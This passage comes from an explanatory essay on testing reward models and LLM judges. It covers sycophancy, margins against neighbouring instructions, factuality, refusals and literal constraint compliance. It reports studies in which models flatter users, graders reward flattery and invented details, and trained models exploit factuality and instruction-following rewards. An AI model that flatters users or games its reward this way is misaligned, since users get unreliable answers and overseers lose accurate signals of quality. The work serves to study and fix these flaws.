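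On ELEPHANT, validation and indirectness improved by 11 to 18 points, but accepting the user's framing and clearing both narrators of wrongdoing did not improve. The paper argues that improving on these requires a model to question the user's account, while the training taught it only to resist claims of authority. In another test, the trained model did no better than the original on opinion questions where the pressure came from the user's emotional investment, such as three years spent defending a position.

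The paper's results on outside benchmarks are a safer guide than its own measure of whether answers follow the evidence. In the main text, a high value on that measure means the model follows the evidence, but in an appendix it means the model ignores the evidence.

### Whether graders prefer flattery

A chatbot can learn to flatter users if the reward model used to train it favors flattery. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment, then scored possible responses with the reward model used to train Claude 2. A convincing response that agreed with the user scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time.

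The flattery behind these figures was unusually good, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each agreeable response from 4,096 attempts. The bare corrections also contained no detail, so part of the 95% reflects a preference for fuller answers. The same reward model did select less sycophantic responses when the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers, which shows that the instruction mattered.

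Responses that differ in only one trait give a cleaner test. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite a response to add one of five traits: flattery, vagueness, jargon, length or list formatting. They then had it rewrite the result to remove the trait. They compared the two rewrites because any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. They showed the pairs to four reward models and three LLM judges, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per trait.

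Overall, the graders preferred the version with the added trait in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with the majority of people in about 40%. Choosing at random would give 50% disagreement, and the reward models disagreed more often than that on vagueness and jargon.

The flattery queries expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People chose the flattering version about half the time, while the LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs.

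Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained a reward model on extra examples in which the rejected response had one of the traits. Its disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon, but rose from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. The original model had already chosen flattery slightly less often than people did, and the training made it choose flattery even less often. The increased disagreement is a failure if the aim is to match people's choices, but people choose the flattering response half the time, so they are a questionable standard for a grader that is supposed to resist flattery.

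Human preferences in training data also slightly favor validating the user. Cheng and colleagues examined pairs of responses to requests for advice in three preference datasets. Preferred responses validated the user 38% of the time, compared with 33% for rejected ones.

A grader can be good at matching responses to questions and still reward agreement. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) examined the Skywork reward model that scored 98.4% on Focus. They had language models propose possible biases, then minimally edit responses to add or remove each one. When users asked for affirmation of a conspiracy theory, the reward model gave higher scores to responses that called the users' vigilance responsible scepticism. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a judge, preferred responses that didn't. On a broad mix of prompts, the same reward model gave slightly lower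 scores to affirmative phrasing, so a general test would probably have missed the problem.

In all these tests of graders, the user's opinion stays the same and the response changes. A grader that gives higher scores to praise of any kind would produce the same results as one that gives higher scores to agreement with this particular user. To tell them apart, a tester would need to reverse the user's opinion and have the grader score the same two responses again.

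### How an instruction margin can reward flattery

That second scoring is an instruction comparison, and here a large margin is a bad sign. Return to the library argument, with three possible responses. One is general praise: "This is a persuasive argument." Another praises the library example in particular. The third says that crime may have been falling everywhere. A grader with a weakness for flattery might give these invented scores:

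| Response | User's library argument | Someone else's library argument | User's argument for a four-day week |
|---|---|---|---|
| General praise | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Praise for the library example | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Criticism of the library argument | 7 | 7 | 2 |

If the neighbouring instruction changes only who wrote the argument, both kinds of praise have a margin of 4 and the honest criticism has a margin of 0. A developer who selected responses by margin would choose flattery, because it fits a prompt from the author much better than a prompt from anybody else. The honest criticism would lose because an honest assessment doesn't depend on who wrote the argument, so it fits both prompts equally well.

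Probabilities have the same problem. If a chatbot is ten times as likely to write the praise when the user wrote the argument, comparing the two prompts adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the praise's score. Criticism that is equally likely under both prompts gains nothing. Flattery therefore looks more specific to the prompt when the chatbot supplying the probabilities is more sycophantic. Backward inference could have a similar flaw, since a response that congratulates the author makes it easier to guess that the user wrote the argument. CARP tends to favour the less flattering of two responses, but both responses in that test gave the same facts, so it doesn't show what happens when flattery changes the verdict.

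Keeping the user's opinion and identity the same in every neighbour, and changing only the task, stops the margin from rewarding flattery for fitting the user, but it does not penalise flattery. With the four-day week as the neighbour, general praise has a margin of 0 and the criticism has a margin of 5. But praise for the library example has a margin of 6, so flattery that mentions the details still scores higher than the criticism.

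For that, the tester needs both comparisons. One possible score is the margin from changing the task minus the size of the gap from changing the author:

score = [R(x, y) − R(x with another task, y)] − |R(x, y) − R(x with another author, y)|

General praise now gets 0 − 4 = −4, praise for the library example gets 6 − 4 = 2, and the criticism gets 5 − 0 = 5, so the honest response ranks first. This score has the same structure as the reward from Mohsin and colleagues, in which evidence should change the answer and pressure should not, although they compare new responses with a baseline instead of rescoring one response.

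The correction works only if how much the grader favors praise depends on who wrote the argument. A grader that gave the detailed praise an 8 regardless of the author would show no gap, and that response would win by 6 to 5. To catch this, testers need an ordinary comparison of responses to arguments whose faults they already know.

### When the answer should adapt to the user

Some facts about the user are part of the instruction and should change the answer. Someone with a peanut allergy needs a different recipe, and a response that ignored the allergy would be dangerous. A beginner needs a simpler explanation than an engineer, but both should receive the same facts. The user's opinion is also part of the instruction when they say "change my mind", as in the earlier example about taxes. In each case, a tester can decide in advance which parts of the answer may vary and compare only the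 rest. For the library argument, the tone and the offer to help with revisions may depend on who wrote it, but the faults identified and the rating should not.

Stated expertise is harder to test because it can count as evidence about the answer. Mohsin and colleagues treat a user's statement as evidence only if it gives reasons. In their example, a user who explains how a drug behaves in the body is supplying evidence, while one who says "As a doctor, you should agree with me" is applying pressure. This distinction is sensible for their experiment, where every prompt already contains evidence on the question. But when a prompt contains none and the model is unsure, a doctor's opinion about a drug is some evidence, so requiring the answer not to change at all would be too strict. A fairer test is whether the answer changes more when the user is a doctor than when the user mentions an equally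 qualified doctor with the same opinion.

Cheng and colleagues accept that validation comforts some people and that indirectness is polite in some cultures, but they also found that models are poor at judging when to hold back. They told GPT-4o to be less sycophantic "when it is appropriate to do so" and tested it on general requests for advice. It accepted the user's framing 58 percentage points less often than people did, but still validated users 71 points more often.

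User preferences can't establish whether a response is sycophantic, because users often prefer sycophantic models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and concludes that sycophancy is harmful. Cheng and colleagues summarise one of its findings as a reduced willingness to take responsibility and apologise. But researchers have rarely asked people how they distinguish support from flattery. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed five ways of measuring sycophancy and found that current research does not evaluate how people perceive the responses. Until it does, testers can check for sycophancy more reliably in verdicts, ratings and facts than in tone.

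## What does a comparison with neighbouring instructions miss?

A large margin shows only that a response suits its own instruction better than it suits neighbouring ones. A flattering, false or dangerous response can pass this test, and some good responses fail it.

### False answers that fit their question

Suppose a user asks when the Titanic sank (1912), and the neighbouring instruction asks when the Lusitania sank (1915). If a model answers "1915", the comparison catches the mistake because that answer is correct for the neighbouring question. It doesn't catch "The Titanic sank in 1915", because that sentence doesn't answer the Lusitania question either. Even a grader that knows the date might give the sentence 3 points under the Titanic question for naming the right ship and 0 under the Lusitania question, which would leave a positive margin.

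FLIP, the backward-inference grader, did little better than chance on the Factuality set of RewardBench 2, probably because all four responses in each item answer the same prompt, so guessing the prompt does little to separate them. To build the set, Malik and colleagues collected ordinary responses to each prompt along with responses from models told to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed.

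An error sometimes does change the guess. In one item from *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, the user wants 20 animated films from the 1990s, and the wrong response includes films it dates to 2001 and 2002. The model guessed that the user wanted films from 1991 to 2005, and the guess's overlap with the real instruction was 0.186, compared with 0.381 for the right response. The error affected the guess because the response stated the later dates. If it had dated those films to 1999, it would have contained more false statements, but the guess might well have stayed within the 1990s.

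Invented details can also raise a score directly. Wang and colleagues gave the Skywork reward model questions about plausible but made-up events. On average, it scored responses 2.52 points higher when they included specific invented details, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred those responses only about 16% of the time. Details invented for one event don't fit other events, so they would probably also widen the margin over neighbouring instructions.

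A separate fact check can catch false claims, but it doesn't test whether the response answers the instruction. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) measures precision as the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims plus one. A response with nine supported claims out of ten gets 9/11, or 0.82. Adding 20 true statements about something else raises this to 29/31, or 0.94. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) confirms that a model can exploit a factuality reward this way when the reward has no term for relevance.

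### Requirements that every neighbour shares

Suppose the given instruction asks how to clean a bathroom with bleach and the neighbour asks how to clean a kitchen with it. A careful answer about bathrooms gets 9 under its own instruction and 4 under the other. If the answer also recommends mixing the bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas, a competent grader might take off 4 points under each instruction. The scores would drop to 5 and 0, but the margin would still be 5.

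Choosing different neighbours doesn't solve this, because nearly every instruction calls for safe and accurate answers. A tester could write a neighbour that asks for dangerous cleaning advice, but a cautious grader might give every response a low score for that neighbour, which would inflate all the margins. It is simpler to check these shared requirements directly on the given instruction.

### Responses that suit two instructions

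A correct response can have a margin of zero because it answers a neighbouring instruction equally well. "Canberra" answers both "What is the capital of Australia?" and "In which city does Australia's parliament meet?" Longer responses can overlap too. A recipe for lentil soup may suit a request for a cheap vegetarian dinner and a request for a high-fibre one equally well.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* reports no cases in its data where different instructions led to the same response, and argues that a detailed response fits only about one plausible instruction. That is reasonable for long answers, where FLIP's lead over LLM judges was largest. But the researchers left out the set with one-word answers, and different instructions are much more likely to lead to the same response when a tester deliberately writes them to be similar.

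The margin is easier to interpret alongside the two scores behind it. Scores of 9 and 9 suggest that the response suits both instructions, while 2 and 2 suggest that it suits neither. If both scores are high, the tester should check whether the neighbouring instruction really needed a different response before blaming the model.

### Refusals

If a user asks how to break into a flat while its owner is on holiday, "Sorry, I can't help with that" is an acceptable response, but it would suit any other harmful request just as well. If the neighbouring instructions are also harmful requests, the refusal has a margin of zero, while a response explaining how to break in has a large one.

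FLIP leaves out the safety items and suggests reversing the signal in such cases, so that a response loses points if it makes the instruction easy to guess. A developer would first need a way to identify harmful requests. The reversed signal would also reward an irrelevant response such as a soup recipe, because it reveals nothing about the request, and would penalise a considerate refusal such as "I can't help you get into someone else's flat, but if you're worried about her, the police can check", because it mentions what the user asked for.

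Lu and colleagues had the same problem with CARP, which measures how well a response predicts the prompt's embedding. They added a cut-off, so that if the preferred response in a training pair looks more off-topic than the rejected one by more than a set amount, training ignores the pair's alignment scores and uses only the human preference. This applied to about 7% of the pairs. Accuracy on safety still fell, from 83.2% to 79.1% with the smaller model and from 89.7% to 88.2% with the larger one. It fell further, to 68.9% and 81.0%, with their version of RRM, which trains on responses borrowed from other prompts. This may be because RRM's rules count a borrowed refusal as the losing response even when the prompt deserves a refusal.

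The cut-off is crude because it doesn't depend on whether the request is harmful. It leaves the signal on when a correct refusal looks only slightly off-topic. It also turns the signal off for harmless requests where raters preferred an answer that drifted from the instruction, though the signal might have been useful there.

A better neighbour is a request that deserves help, such as "I've locked myself out of my flat. How can I get in?" A judge that distinguishes the two requests might score the refusal 8 under the burglary request and 2 under this one, a margin of 6. This works only for graders that assess whether a refusal is appropriate. FLIP and CARP mostly detect the topic, so they would still rate the refusal a poor match for both requests.

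### Literal compliance

Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence summary of a report, and the model writes a single sentence of 200 words. The response passes the comparison by a large margin, because it obeys the instruction and would break a neighbouring instruction to use three sentences. But the comparison misses that the user almost certainly wanted something quick to read.

Training on constraints can encourage this kind of response. According to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced the IFBench benchmark, models trained with program-checked rewards sometimes put the constraint ahead of the rest of the instruction. Adding a general reward model's score to the program-checked reward slightly lowered constraint accuracy but improved the model's result on AlpacaEval 2, which rates whole responses. Published scores may not show the problem. *Diagnosing and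 Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis reports only constraint satisfaction for IFBench.

That paper uses Bayes' rule to explain what such rewards leave out. Write r for the request without its constraint, c for the constraint and y for the response. Then

log p(y | r, c) = log p(y | r) + log p(c | r, y) − log p(c | r).

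The first term on the right measures how likely the response is as an answer to the request alone. The second reflects whether the response satisfies the constraint, and the third is the same for every response. A reward based only on compliance keeps the second term and drops the first. The paper's method, CALIF, adjusts the program's result according to how likely the response is for that prompt.

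A margin based on probabilities can have the same gap. If the neighbour is the request without its constraint, the margin is log p(y | r, c) − log p(y | r). This subtracts log p(y | r), the term that the compliance reward lacks. A 200-word sentence is an unlikely summary under both instructions, so its margin can still be large.

A tester can catch a literal reading by spelling it out in a neighbour, such as "Summarise the report in one sentence of any length", but only if they think of the loophole first. A grader that understands the user's purpose should score the 200-word sentence higher under this neighbour than under the original, which makes the margin negative.

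### Instructions that the grader misreads

Suppose a user asks for a plan for a biennial festival (held every two years), and the neighbouring instruction specifies a biannual one (held twice a year). A grader that swaps the two meanings might give a twice-a-year plan 9 under the given instruction and 3 under the neighbour. The wrong plan then has a margin of 6, and a correct plan could have a margin of −6. If the grader instead treats both words as meaning twice a year, every plan has a margin of zero, so the tester can at least see that something is wrong.

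A paraphrase can expose the first error. Replacing "biennial" with "held every two years" should leave the score unchanged, but here the wrong plan's score would drop from 9 to about 3.

Adding more judges is less effective, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine LLM judges. The number of independent votes they are worth is then

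9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

All nine were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item.

### Whether compliance and quality can be separated

In the three-part description of a score, generic quality was a fixed number of points for each response, but many features are good only for some requests. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) give the example in *RATE* of a recipe, which could help answer a question about cooking but not one about history.

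The same is true of formatting. Wang and colleagues found that turning text into a list raised the Skywork reward model's score by only 0.02 points on a broad mix of prompts, but by 2.30 points when users wanted a how-to guide for an everyday task. The choice of neighbouring instructions determines whether those 2.30 points count as quality or fit. If the neighbours are all how-to requests, a list raises the score by about the same amount under each, so the increase cancels out. It stays in the margin and counts as fit if the neighbours come from the broad mix.

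The tester decides what a comparison can detect by choosing which features all the neighbouring instructions call for. For example, comparing a guide with requests for guides to other tasks, all of similar length and tone, helps show whether it describes the right task. To check whether the guide's length or tone suits the request, the tester has to vary those instead.

Judges may still mix up the criteria after the tester has defined them. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested this with 1,000 texts and 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one quality. One edit made a summary contradict the conversation it described. GPT-3.5 rightly lowered its score for avoiding contradictions by 3.68 points, but it also lowered its score for grammar by 2.78 points, although the edit left the grammar intact. GPT-4 was better at noticing damage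 to the quality it was rating but worse at ignoring damage to others. Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently.

These are old models, and more recent evidence is milder. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had LLM judges score student essays on several criteria and measured the halo effect, in which a general impression influences every score. On the two essay sets where trained people had rated the same criteria, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli regards the comparison as unsettled because small changes in the analysis can reverse it.

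Asking about each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the effect, from a median correlation of 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests by default for this reason. A tester who asks whether a response complied should therefore not ask for an overall rating in the same request.

### Rewrites that change too much

Separating fit from quality also requires neighbours that differ from the original only in the intended way. Language models often fix other things when they rewrite a text. Reber and colleagues demonstrate the problem by testing whether starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score. It shouldn't, but they had added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the typos without being asked, and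 the score rose to −5.6. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

The researchers solve this by rewriting the text twice. GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, and this also scored −5.6. Both rewrites lack the typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero. The researchers prove that the method gives the right answer on average if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of the intended change.

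A tester could do the same with instructions. Suppose a user types the question about subtractive colours with several spelling mistakes, and a model turns it into a tidy question about additive colours. A grader might score responses differently under the tidy question because it is easier to read. The tester can have the model change the tidy question back to subtractive colours and use that version instead of the user's. Both questions are then tidy, and they still differ in which colours they ask about.

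This correction can't restore information that the first rewrite removed. If the neighbour omits a word limit, someone has to give the model the limit again when it rewrites the instruction, or it may invent a different one. A person still has to check the result, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective.

### Combining the margin with an absolute score

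Several of these blind spots call for combining the margin with the response's score under the given instruction, its absolute score. To compare ways of doing this, suppose a user asks how long to boil a large egg for a firm yolk, and the neighbour asks about a runny yolk. There are three candidates:

- The generic answer is true but vague: "It depends on the egg, so boil a test one first."
- The false answer is specific: "For a firm yolk, boil a large egg for three minutes."
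- The off-target answer is a polished and accurate guide to runny yolks.

The table gives invented scores out of 10. Each weighted sum is the absolute score plus the margin times a weight. The last column excludes answers with an absolute score below 6 and ranks the rest by margin.

| Answer | Absolute score | Score under neighbour | Margin | Sum, weight 1 | Sum, weight 0.2 | Minimum of 6, then margin |
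|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6.0 | first |
| False | 5 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 5.8 | rejected |
| Off-target | 7 | 9 | −2 | 5 | 6.6 | second |

The generic answer is arguably the best of the three, because it is true and the user can act on it. The off-target answer has the highest absolute score, and the false one has the largest margin. No weighted sum of the two measures puts the generic answer first, because it beats the false answer only if the weight on the margin is below 0.25, and the off-target answer only if that weight is above 0.5.

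In a weighted sum, a large margin can make up for a false statement. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses a weighted sum of precision, detail and a relevance term, which is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The relevance term discourages irrelevant filler, but the weights still determine how much inaccuracy it can offset.

Developers should weight the criteria themselves instead of leaving it to the judge. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that judges given five explicit criteria put extra weight on completeness and style in their overall verdicts. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges' scores on the separate criteria explained 10% to 74% of the variation in their overall verdicts, depending on the judge.

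The minimum score gives the right ranking here, but only because the grader noticed that the false answer was poor. If the grader had given it an 8, that answer would have passed and won on its margin. A minimum on a separate fact check would be safer. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) includes a rule of this kind, under which a response with any invented detail loses to one without, regardless of style or length. For a question about the main ingredient of chocolate, "cocoa beans" beats a long essay that adds coconut oil. This rule can also favour vague answers, since they make few claims that could be wrong. Ranking the passing responses by margin helps to counter this.

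The minimum is also hard to set. At 7, the rule would reject the generic answer and choose the guide to runny yolks, unless the developer also required a margin of at least zero. The right level depends on the judge too. The judges' scores in Sunkavalli's study correlated about equally well with human marks, but their averages for the same essays differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on their human marks but failed on one cheap model's scores. Adjusting that model's scores using 100 human-marked essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, so a developer has to recheck the minimum after every update. A margin doesn't change if a judge is stricter by the same amount on every score.

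Reporting the two scores separately avoids having to choose a weight or a minimum. The three answers would get 6 and 0, 5 and 4, and 7 and −2, and a person could see what is wrong with each. Similarly, Chen and colleagues prove that averaging how often a judge rightly keeps its verdict with how often it rightly changes it gives the same score to a judge that never changes its verdict and one that always does.

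Separate scores work well for comparing models and finding faults, but best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning need a ranking or a single reward. For these uses, a developer can set minimum scores for truth and safety, because a good margin over neighbouring instructions should not make up for a failure on either. The developer can also keep the separate scores to check what the combined rule is selecting.
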